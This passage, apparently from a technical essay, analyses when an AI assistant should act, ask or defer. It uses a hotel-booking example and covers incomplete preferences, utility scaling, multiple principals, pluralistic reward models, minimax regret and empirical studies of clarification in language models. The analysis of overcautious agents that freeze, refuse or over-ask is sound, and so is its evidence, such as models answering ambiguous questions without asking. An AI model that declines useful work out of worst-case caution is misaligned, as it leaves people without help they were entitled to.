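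An assistant that assumes a single utility function has to treat the reversals as mistakes. It would conclude that refusing is worth 5.5 and refunding 4.5, and that the employee picks the worse option 31% of the time. If it is sure of those figures, it expects 5.5 from refusing on its own and about 5.2 from deferring, so it doesn't defer. This is the same result as the earlier one about error-prone humans, even though the employee made no error.

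Benavoli and colleagues call current alignment training "flawed from the start" because it forces such answers. Their result is narrower than this claim, since it applies only to an assistant that is sure of its 5.5 and 4.5. The varying weight is also an assumption about how people settle conflicts, although other mechanisms have similar effects.

The employee wavers between options that differ greatly on both counts, unlike someone who errs only when little is at stake. An assistant that treats the employee's reversals as noise will not notice that it is imposing a large loss on one of those counts.

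### Letting people keep several options

The remedy that Benavoli and colleagues propose is to let people select more than one option, and to learn several utility functions from their selections. They demonstrate it on options described by a single number, for a simulated person with two hidden utilities:

| Option | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 7.25 | 1.79 |
| 5.2 | 9.1 | 8.88 |
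| 6.8 | 9.47 | 3.05 |

The person judges options by two utilities and picks 6.8 over 2.8 because it is better on both. The person keeps both options when offered 5.2 and 6.8, since each is better on one utility. The program recovered both utilities from 100 such choices, though only up to changes that preserve the order of the options.

The program is an ordinary Bayesian learner with one probability distribution over pairs of utility functions. A single distribution can therefore describe an agent's uncertainty about a preference that is itself incomplete. Benavoli and colleagues stress that whether an agent's beliefs are precise is a separate question from whether a person's preferences are.

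The agent then compares actions by maximality or E-admissibility, applied to utilities instead of probabilities, and may be left with more than one action. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the person chooses without error, neither acting nor doing nothing ever dominates deferring. They add that this result holds when one action is strictly better than the other, and that otherwise the agent remains undecided and takes no action.

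Averaging can lead an agent to act even when its principal would be torn between the options. Suppose Rob could move Alice to another hotel. With equal probability, the new hotel is either 6 points better for quiet and 4 worse for convenience, or 4 worse for quiet and 6 better for convenience. On average it is 1 point better for both, so Rob would move her. But Alice would be torn in either case if she knew the facts. If she stays put when she is torn, deferring to her gains nothing in quiet or convenience, so acting is better than deferring on both, by Rob's averages.

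Two rules that the philosopher Caspar Hare described in 2010 give different answers in this case. *Prospectism* calculates expected utility separately under each utility function, so it requires the move. *Deferentialism* lets the agent use a different utility function in each state of the world, so it also permits staying, which is better for convenience in one state and for quiet in the other. Deferentialism suits an assistant that can ask, because it keeps Rob from resolving a conflict that Alice hasn't resolved just because he doesn't know the facts.

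### The problem of scale

These rules can leave several options standing. Rules that pick one have to compare numbers from different utility functions, and those numbers have no common unit. Take two options, A and B, and two utility functions, u₁ and u₂:

| | u₁ | u₂ | Lowest | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 7 |

Maxmin picks B, while an equal-weight average and minimax regret pick A. Now multiply u₂ by 5:

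| | u₁ | 5 × u₂ | Lowest | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 20 | 3 | 11.5 | 7 |

All three choices reverse, although the multiplication doesn't change the preferences that u₂ represents. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit likewise multiplies every reading by a constant and adds another constant without making anything warmer. Maxmin is the most fragile of the three rules because adding 10 to u₂ would also reverse its choice, while the choices based on averages and regrets would remain unchanged.

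This problem did not arise for the credal sets in earlier sections because their members shared one utility function, but a Bayesian can still face it. If u₁ and u₂ are two hypotheses about what Alice wants, Rob needs a common unit before it can average them. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes the same difficulty for agents that are unsure which moral theory is right. If one theory's values are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second gets far too much weight. The problem was not visible in the hotel example because every possible value of U was on one scale from the start.

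### Ways to fix the scale

The simplest method rescales each utility function so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. If A and B are the only options, they tie. Suppose Rob can also book nothing, which is worth 0 under both functions. A then scores 1 and 0.5, B scores 0.3 and 1, and all three rules pick A. But if booking nothing is worth −60 under u₁, perhaps because Alice would have nowhere to sleep, B's score under u₁ rises to 0.9 and all three rules pick B. The choice between A and B can therefore depend on the value of an option that nobody would choose.

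*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves that any statistical normalization method that sets its scale separately for each decision can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A. The article therefore argues for setting the scale once, across all the decisions an agent might face, but few agents could work out where an option falls in that range.

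The article also criticises the 0-to-1 rule with the case of Sophie, who gives 1% credence to an absolute ban on lying and 99% to a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. The rule makes a single lie as bad as the worst of these outcomes, so Sophie must not lie to a murderer even to save her family. To give each theory, or each person, equal influence, the article tentatively favours giving every function the same variance, a measure of how widely its values spread around their average.

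It is reasonable to give two people who share an assistant an equal say, but this is less obviously right for two concerns of one person. Alice may care far more about quiet than about breakfast, and equal variances would give both concerns the same weight.

Another method, used in Hare's deferentialism, picks two outcomes and requires each to have the same score in every utility function. For Rob and two travellers, the outcomes could be no booking and a $50 refund. This assumes that $50 matters equally to both travellers.

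A scale can also come from how consistently people choose. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume, as in the off-switch game's model of human error, that someone who values one option d more than another picks it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where β is the same for everyone and, unlike before, a larger β means steadier choices. Someone who picks A 90% of the time then has a stronger preference than someone who picks it 60% of the time. But if people differ in how erratic they are, this method mistakes decisiveness for strength of feeling.

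John Nash's bargaining solution needs no common unit, because it multiplies the parties' gains over a default. If the default is no booking, worth 0 under both u₁ and u₂, A scores 10 × 2 = 20 and B scores 3 × 4 = 12. Multiplying u₂ by 5 changes the scores to 100 and 60, so A still wins. The result does depend on the default's value. If no booking is worth −60 under u₁, A scores 70 × 2 = 140 and B scores 63 × 4 = 252, so B wins.

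### When several principals disagree

Suppose u₁ is Alice's utility and u₂ is Ben's, on a scale they both accept, and the two will share a hotel. If Rob treated u₁ and u₂ as equally likely accounts of what "the user" wants, it would book A, with an expected utility of 6. It would also give up as much as 1 unit of utility to learn which account is true, because it could then choose A for 10 if u₁ is true or B for 4 if u₂ is true, an average of 7. But Rob already knows what both of them want, so there is nothing to learn. If it asked anyway and Ben answered first, Rob would switch to B and leave Alice with a utility of 3.

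The same equal weights make sense if they represent how much each person counts. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) sets out a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that supports them. Suppose each person and the group satisfy the axioms of expected utility, the group's ranking treats people alike, and the group is indifferent whenever everyone in it is. The group must then rank options by the sum of people's utilities. For Alice and Ben, that sum favors A. Unlike probabilities, these weights should not change when Rob learns more about their tastes. The theorem doesn't supply the common unit needed to add people's utilities.

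Current models do not reliably apply any such rule. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that models trained to serve one user may settle conflicts in favour of whoever words a request more assertively. Deferring is also harder, because it is unclear whom to defer to. According to *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for agents that work for different principals, sometimes nobody has the authority to decide. The principals then have to agree among themselves, follow a policy they settled in advance, or go to an arbiter they all accept.

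Disagreement also gives people a reason to lie. Benavoli and colleagues show that a principal gains nothing by misreporting preferences to an assistant that serves only them, but they expect that deception may arise when it serves several principals. If Ben knows that Rob adds up utilities, he can falsely claim that B is worth 40 to him. Rescaling the utilities doesn't solve this. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that any method of setting a common scale is vulnerable to lying if it respects unanimous preferences and no single party dictates the result.

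### Reward models that keep disagreement

Developers of language models face this problem with thousands of people at once. They train a reward model, a program that scores responses by how much people would like them, and usually give each response a single score for everybody. Gölz and colleagues call the imaginary person whose preferences match those scores a "mythical" user.

Suppose 70% of people value response A at 0.3 and B at 0, while the other 30% value A at 0 and B at 1. With β = 5, A wins about 57% of comparisons, so a single reward model ranks A higher, even though B has the higher average utility (0.30 against 0.21). Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can fully avoid such losses if each person makes only one comparison. With β = 5, every method has some population for which it achieves at most about 39% of the best possible average utility.

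In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of reward models and give each a weight. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses, the models that prefer one of them have a total weight equal to the fraction of people who prefer it. They add models one at a time, training each to correct the errors left by the earlier ones.

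Halpern and colleagues tested this on four datasets. In three, human annotators judged each pair of responses, and on average 63%, 74% and 84% of them sided with the majority. In the fourth, other models supplied the judgements, and the average was 76%. The researchers trained eight reward models for each dataset and measured the squared difference between predicted and actual vote shares. Sets of two to four models already had a lower error than the best possible single model, which would always side with the majority. The gains tapered off at around six models.

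That comparison is with a model that can only pick a winner. If 63% of people prefer a response, such a model has an error of at least 0.37², or about 0.14. A single forecaster that predicted 63% would have no error. The set adds several consistent points of view. A developer can use them to show the user a range of answers, let the user choose a point of view, or draw one at random in proportion to its weight.

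Those points of view may not belong to real groups, because different populations can produce the same votes. Suppose half the guests rank three hotels A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. The votes on every pair then split evenly. They would also split evenly if half the guests ranked the hotels B, A, C and half C, A, B. Everyone's second choice is B in the first population and A in the second, so pairwise votes cannot show which hotel is the compromise. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) gives this kind of ambiguity as a reason to collect richer feedback than pairwise votes.

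Other reward models produce a distribution of scores for each response. The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) refines random noise step by step into a score. Repeating this many times gives a sample of scores, which may cluster around several values. The clusters became more distinct as human annotators disagreed more. For ordinary scoring, however, Wang and colleagues average the sample into one number, which discards the information about disagreement.

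Comparisons alone also don't determine the scale of such distributions. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding coarse labels of each response's quality, which work like the anchors described above.

### Asking for a decision

If Alice has no preference between two hotels yet, asking "Which do you prefer?" encourages her to invent one, and Rob may then store her answer as a lasting fact about her. Rob could instead tell her that one hotel is quieter and the other is closer to her meetings, and ask her to decide which one to book. Rob should follow her decision but record it as a decision about this trip, since she may weigh quiet differently next time.

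She should also be able to say that she can't choose. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) includes this answer in the learning process and gives two main reasons for it: the person may lack information or find the question ambiguous, or their objectives may conflict. Rob can look up missing information, such as the walking time or the noise at night. If the trouble is a lack of experience, it can suggest trying one night before booking a week. If quiet and convenience conflict, more facts won't help, and somebody has to decide.

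When Alice's preferences are unsettled, Rob can't use the value-of-information formula to work out whether to ask her, because her decision doesn't reveal a value she had already placed on each option. A designer has to give him a rule for when to ask. If Alice is torn between two restaurants for lunch, Rob can pick either without going against anything she wants. If the options differ greatly on something she cares about, or nobody can undo the choice, Rob should leave it to her.

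When Rob picks for Alice, it has to remember what it picked. Suppose Alice is torn between A and B, even when A comes with a $5 voucher. Rob may trade A and the voucher for B, and later trade B for A alone. Each trade is permissible on its own, but together they cost Alice $5.

When an agent has several principals, the most useful thing to ask may be how they want to decide. Alice and Ben may never agree on a hotel, but they may well agree on who chooses it, or on taking turns. Rob should ask them before they have seen the hotels, when neither knows which answer would favour them.

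## What caution costs

Every question Rob asks Alice and Ben takes up some of their time. A cautious agent also passes up plans its principal would have liked, and it can do harm by doing nothing.

To compare these losses in the hotel example, suppose Rob considers 100 hotels for Alice, its probability curve for U is flat from −40 to 60, and each question lowers her utility by 5. On average, she would enjoy 60 of the stays, gaining 1,800 in total, and dislike the other 40, losing 800.

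| What Rob does every time | Good stays missed | Bad stays booked | Alice's time | Total for Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 0 | −800 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Ask | 0 | 0 | −500 | 1,300 |
| Do nothing | −1,800 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is best here, but if each question subtracted 20 instead of 5, the total for asking would be −200 and Alice would be better off with no assistant.

The table treats doing nothing as harmless. If Rob is looking at the last free room in a city where Alice has a meeting the next morning, doing nothing might be worth −50. Since U is never below −40, even the worst room would be better than none, so Rob should book without asking.

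Waiting for an answer can do harm too, because someone else may take the room. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 again, but there is a 20% chance that Rob loses the room while he waits. Asking is then worth 0.8 × 18 = 14.4 before subtracting c, so Rob should ask only if c is below 4.4, rather than below 8. If the chance of losing the room is above about 44%, Rob should book straight away, even if Alice wouldn't mind the question.

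### Missed actions and human reviews

Strict guarantees can make an agent miss many good actions. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which three language models debate multiple-choice questions. The system acts on their answer only if it can show that the answer is probably right, and otherwise hands the question to a person. To check this, it takes the models' accuracy on similar past questions and subtracts one allowance for imperfect similarity and another for chance.

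With the settings in the experiments, the allowance for chance is at least 7.6 percentage points. Even if the models had been right on all 512 of the most similar past questions, the system could credit them with only about 92% accuracy. A principal who accepts wrong actions in 10% of cases would need 95%, because the method sets aside half of that 10% for other sources of error. The system would therefore hand over every question.

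Wang and colleagues instead set the permitted error rate for each dataset according to its difficulty. The system then acted on up to 84% of questions and made only 9% to 12% of the errors it was allowed. This is largely because they chose permitted rates that were at least ten times the error rate in training. But a principal still has to permit about ten wrong actions for each one the system makes.

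How much of the principal's time an agent takes also depends on how well it can tell which of its answers are wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 16 agents on 750 clinical audits, which ask questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach a reliability of 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Over 1,000 audits, that is 96 more reviews for GPT-5.4.

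### Why worst-case agents freeze

A worst-case rule ignores the benefits lost by not acting. If Rob's set contains one theory in which booking leads to disaster, that disaster is the worst case for booking, no matter how many other theories predict a good stay. Doing nothing is worth 0 under every theory, so Rob does nothing. The maxmin Rob that stopped asking as its credal set widened had the same problem.

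An agent that can spend money or send messages will nearly always have such a theory in its set. Any payment could expose Alice's card to fraud, and any email could reach the wrong person. Experience may not rule the theory out, because the theory can fit everything Rob has seen so far.

The rule can keep Rob from acting even when Rob's choice has no effect on the disaster. Suppose U is between 20 and 60 in all but one of Rob's theories. With those theories alone, a worst-case Rob would book. In the remaining theory, Alice's employer is about to close, which is worth −1,000 to her whatever Rob does, and a hotel stay would make her 5 worse off. Booking is now worth −1,005 at worst, doing nothing −1,000, and asking −1,000 − c. Rob therefore does nothing, which avoids a possible loss of 5 but forgoes a gain to Alice of at least 20 in every other theory.

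### Minimax regret

The main remedy is minimax regret. The agent compares each action with the best it could have done in the same circumstances, and chooses the action whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. Leonard Savage suggested the rule but did not endorse it.

If Alice's employer closes, she loses 1,000 whatever Rob does, so that loss does not count towards any action's regret. Booking has a regret of 5 in that theory and none in the others. Doing nothing has a regret of up to 60, and asking always has a regret of c. Therefore, if c is below 5, Rob asks, and otherwise he books.

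Now suppose Rob knows only that U lies between −30 and 60. If it books and the stay is worth −30, its regret is 30. If it does nothing and the stay would have been worth 60, its regret is 60. If it asks, it gets the better of the two options but loses c, so its regret is c. The table compares this with the other two rules.

| Rule | What Rob assumes about U | Booking | Doing nothing | Asking | When Rob asks |
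|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility (highest wins) | Flat curve from −40 to 60 | 10 | 0 | 18 − c | c below 8 |
| Worst case (highest wins) | Between −30 and 60 | −30 | 0 | −c | Never |
| Minimax regret (lowest wins) | Between −30 and 60 | 30 | 60 | c | c below 30 |

If Alice cannot be reached, a Rob that minimises regret books the hotel, while a worst-case Rob does nothing.

Minimax regret doesn't make Rob reckless. If the booking could also turn out to be worth −1,000, the largest possible regret from booking rises to 1,000. In that case, if c is below 60, Rob asks, and otherwise Rob does nothing.

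However, the rule can make Rob ask too often. Rob asks whenever c is below the smaller of the *largest* gain and the *largest* loss from booking, no matter how unlikely they are. Expected utility uses the expected gain and loss instead. The confident Rob, whose curve runs from −10 to 90, is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, but the rule would make it ask whenever c is below 10. Under expected utility, it would ask only when c is below 0.5.

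Letting Rob choose at random lowers the limit a little. If U lies between −30 and 60, Rob could book with probability 2/3 and otherwise do nothing. Its expected regret is then at most 20 (a third of 60, or two thirds of 30), so it should ask only if c is below 20.

The calculation also assumes that Alice's answers are always right. If they are wrong with probability e, and Rob always follows them, the expected regret of asking can be as high as c + 60e. Rob should then ask rather than book if c is below 30 − 60e, which is 24 when e is 10%. Minimax regret doesn't need probabilities for what Alice wants, but it does need a limit on how often she misstates it. Without that limit, the regret of asking could be 60 + c, so Rob never asks.

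### Choosing questions by regret

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use regret to choose which questions to ask the user. Their agent knows how its actions change the world, but it has only a lower and an upper limit on how much the user values each action in each situation.

The agent finds the policy whose worst-case regret is smallest. If that regret is 3, no other policy can be more than 3 better, whatever the user's true values are. If this is good enough, the agent stops asking. Otherwise it asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether an action is worth at least 15, and uses the answer to tighten one of the limits.

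To choose what to ask about, the agent weights the width of each action's interval by how often its current policy and the rival policy that would cause it the most regret would take that action. It therefore asks nothing about an action that neither policy ever takes, even if the interval is wide.

The best question for Rob to ask is whether U is at least 0, because either answer reduces its regret to zero. Regan and Boutilier's agent would ask whether U is at least 15, the middle of the interval. A yes would also reduce regret to zero. After a no, U would lie between −30 and 15, so Rob would do nothing and could miss a stay worth up to 15.

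In 20 simulated problems with 50 unknown values each, the agent needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a policy it could prove was optimal, and fewer than 50 to find a nearly optimal one. By the end, its intervals still had 68% of their original total width. An agent that always asked about the widest interval reduced the total width to 16%, but its regret fell more slowly, and most of what it learned made no difference to its decisions.

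A second test, on dividing computing resources between servers, had 900 unknown values. The regret-based agent asked about 12% of them, while an agent that used the worst-case rule asked about 68%. In the first test, the regret-based agent also had better worst-case results than agents that optimised for the worst case, except after the first few questions. However, the simulated users in both tests always answered correctly, and few people would answer 50 questions about a hotel.

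Recent work applies similar ideas to language models. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues separate uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about what the model will predict, and use this distinction to decide which questions to ask and when to stop. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* rewards agents during training for asking questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and make later actions more reliable.

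### The objection from irrelevant options

The standard objection to minimax regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose Rob doesn't know whether Alice wants quiet or company:

| Hotel | If she wants quiet | If she wants company | Largest regret, A and B only | Largest regret, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 12 | Not available | 8 |

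Rob books A when only A and B are available. When C becomes available, Rob switches to B, although neither A nor B has changed. An agent that maximises expected utility might switch to C, but adding C could never make it switch from A to B.

A defender can reply that C does reveal something relevant. If Alice wants company, A now falls 10 short of the best available choice, instead of 4. A promise that no available choice would have been much better necessarily depends on which choices are available.

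The objection still matters in practice because other people may control the list. The owner of hotel B could advertise a room like C just to draw Rob away from A. A designer can make this harder by fixing the list of comparisons before Rob searches.

### Asking only when the answer would help

Another approach limits how often an agent fails to ask when it should have. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, study an agent that drafts an answer or a plan and then decides whether to get support. Support could be a question to a person, a search or a calculation. If the agent goes ahead alone when support would have improved the result, it has missed support. The missed-support error is

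P(the agent acts alone | support would have helped).

The aim is to seek support as rarely as possible while keeping this error below a chosen limit.

Kiyani and colleagues define the value of support as the probability that it would improve the result, given the request and the draft. They prove that the best policy is to seek support whenever this value is above a threshold, choosing at random at the threshold if necessary. Each use of support adds the same amount to the total, so the agent should start where support is most likely to help and continue until it has caught enough of the cases where support helps.

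For example, suppose Rob considers 300 hotels. For 100 of them there is a 50% chance that asking Alice would improve the result, for another 100 the chance is 20%, and for the rest it is 2%. On average, asking would help in 72 cases. To miss no more than 10% of these, Rob has to ask about roughly 65 of them. It should ask about every hotel in the first group, 74 in the second and none in the third, for a total of 174 questions. If it picked hotels at random, it would have to ask about 270.

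The theorem confirms that an agent's confidence is the wrong thing to measure. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* similarly argues that the key question is whether stepping in would change the outcome, not how likely the agent is to fail.

But a probability of improvement, like a fixed confidence threshold, doesn't account for the stakes. Kiyani and colleagues suggest measuring the size of the improvement instead, but leave this to future work. They also don't account for some questions being more burdensome than others.

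### Learning from occasional random questions

An agent doesn't know the value of support in advance, and it finds out whether support would have helped only when it gets some. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm therefore asks a few extra questions at random:

1. The agent gives each case a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely support is to help.
2. If the score is at or above a threshold λ, it seeks support. If not, it still does so with a small probability μ.
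3. If it got support and the support helped, it updates the threshold. Otherwise the threshold stays the same.

The update is

λ(next) = λ − (η/p) × (m − α),

where α is the target for the missed-support error and η controls the size of the steps. If the score was at or above the threshold, p is 1 and m is 0. If it was below, p is μ and m is 1 − μ.

Suppose α is 20%, μ is 10% and η is 0.01. A useful question above the threshold raises λ by 0.002, so Rob will ask slightly less often. A useful question below the threshold lowers λ by 0.07. The second step is much larger because each random question stands for about ten similar cases, and Rob didn't ask in most of them.

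The guarantee makes no assumption about where the cases come from. Let N be the number of cases so far in which support would have helped. With probability at least 1 − δ, the missed-support error is at most

α + (1 + 2η/μ)/(ηN) + √(8L/(μN)) + 4L/(3μN), where L = ln(4/δ).

With the settings above and δ = 5%, the error could exceed its target by 77 percentage points after 1,000 such cases, and by 6 points after 100,000. The guarantee is therefore of little use for an assistant with one user, though the error settled near its target in the experiments. More random questions would tighten the guarantee but take more of the user's time.

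### Support in four applications

Kiyani and colleagues tested three older models on four kinds of task, each with a different form of support. In medical diagnosis, the support was further symptoms and test results. In questions about tables, it was a database query. In household planning, a resident told a robot where things were and what constraints applied. In mathematics, a stronger model gave hints.

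The table shows what the models did when they decided for themselves. The first figure in each cell is how often the model sought support, and the second is its missed-support error.

| Task | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemini-2.5-Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 23%, 71% | 47%, 53% | 54%, 28% |
| Questions about tables | 76%, 11% | 46%, 43% | 30%, 63% |
| Household planning | 42%, 58% | 63%, 34% | 49%, 46% |
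| Mathematics | 28%, 71% | 65%, 14% | 53%, 37% |

An agent that sought support at random in 42% of cases would miss 58% of the cases where support would have helped. So where these two rates add up to about 100%, the model did no better than chance. This was true of Qwen in household planning and mathematics, and of Gemini in diagnosis. Gemini also sought hints on 65% of the mathematics problems, although hints would have helped with only 4%.

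For each model and task, Kiyani and colleagues set the algorithm's target to the model's own missed-support error, then compared how often the algorithm and the model sought support. With a score learned from the text of the request, the algorithm sought support less often than the model in all 12 combinations of model and task. With a score that started from the model's stated confidence and learned corrections to it, the algorithm did so in 11. The stated confidence alone was unreliable, and using it sometimes made the algorithm seek support more often than the model.

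In a separate test on diagnosis, scoring the request alone worked about as well as scoring the request and the draft together, so an agent could decide before doing any work whether to ask. But these tasks mostly involve missing facts. Even in the household task, the resident mainly told the robot about the room, so the results are only indirect evidence about questions of taste.

### Models that notice ambiguity but don't ask

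Language models can often tell that a question is ambiguous but answer it anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as who played Annie, which could refer to several films. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the questions, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

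Giving the models relevant passages from Wikipedia made them ask even less. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards direct answers, so models learn not to express uncertainty. The instructions, which told the models to answer, may also have contributed. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-4.1, are well behind current ones.

Making the models act on their judgements would create a different problem, because most of them were worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones. If a model mistook half of the clear questions for ambiguous ones and asked about each, its users would get more than 200 needless requests for clarification.

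### How often coding agents ask

Programming tasks show more clearly what asking questions achieves, because researchers can test whether the code works. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) removed important details from real software problems. They had one agent look for missing information and another write the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this pair solved 69.4% of the problems, while a single agent that could also ask questions solved 61.2%.

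*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article about this work, gives further figures from the study. Claude solved 54.8% of the problems without asking anything and 70.4% with full instructions. The pair asked questions on 69% of the problems, averaging about three questions each time. On the problems where it didn't ask, its success rate was almost the same as that of the agent that could not ask, so it seems to have judged correctly which problems didn't need questions.

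This works out to about 210 questions per 100 problems and about 15 more problems solved than without asking, or about 14 questions for each extra solution. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the user values a solution and how much each question bothers them.

Another model, Kimi K2.6, asked too many questions in the same two-agent system. It asked on 87% of the problems, with nearly nine questions each time, or about 760 questions per 100 problems. That is more than three times as many as Claude asked, and Kimi K2.6 also solved 69.4% of the problems.

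Poor questions also waste time. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), a user asked coding models to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder immediately asked whether this meant sorting and in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about other details first and took three turns to get to the order, while CodeLlama-70B guessed.

Agents built on newer models still miss important questions. *CONTRA* (2026) tested coding agents that used GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a limit of five questions. It found that agents often fail to ask necessary questions under methods that let the model decide whether to ask, including Edwards and Schuster's. Its own method searches widely for possible questions and then filters out the unnecessary ones. With all four models, this method best balanced asking necessary questions against avoiding unnecessary ones.

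Counting questions does not show how many a person will tolerate. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), for example, the agent questions a simulated user that has the full instructions. Real users may get annoyed, answer carelessly or turn the agent off, so the tenth question may do much more harm than the first. Rob could allow for this by raising c after each question.

### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It states that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and treats the risk of too much caution as being as real as the risk of harm.

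This wording is incompatible with a worst-case rule that always scores inaction as 0. It is closer to minimax regret, which counts both a good stay Alice misses and a bad one she gets. It also fits expected utility if the utilities include the harm of doing nothing.

The Model Spec (OpenAI, version of 27 October 2025) tells the assistant to consider "which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". It treats misunderstandings separately from mistakes in carrying out a task, and for those mistakes it recommends measures such as limiting side effects and expressing uncertainty.

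Like the value of information, the advice on questions depends on whether an answer could change what the agent does. KnowNo's rule is less similar, because it can make a robot ask about two identical bowls.

These documents describe what the companies want, which may differ from what their models do. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as partly "a target for where we want model behavior to go". The wording also doesn't specify how much a question burdens the user. To ask "as appropriate", Rob would still have to know whether interrupting Alice makes her worse off by 5 or by 20.
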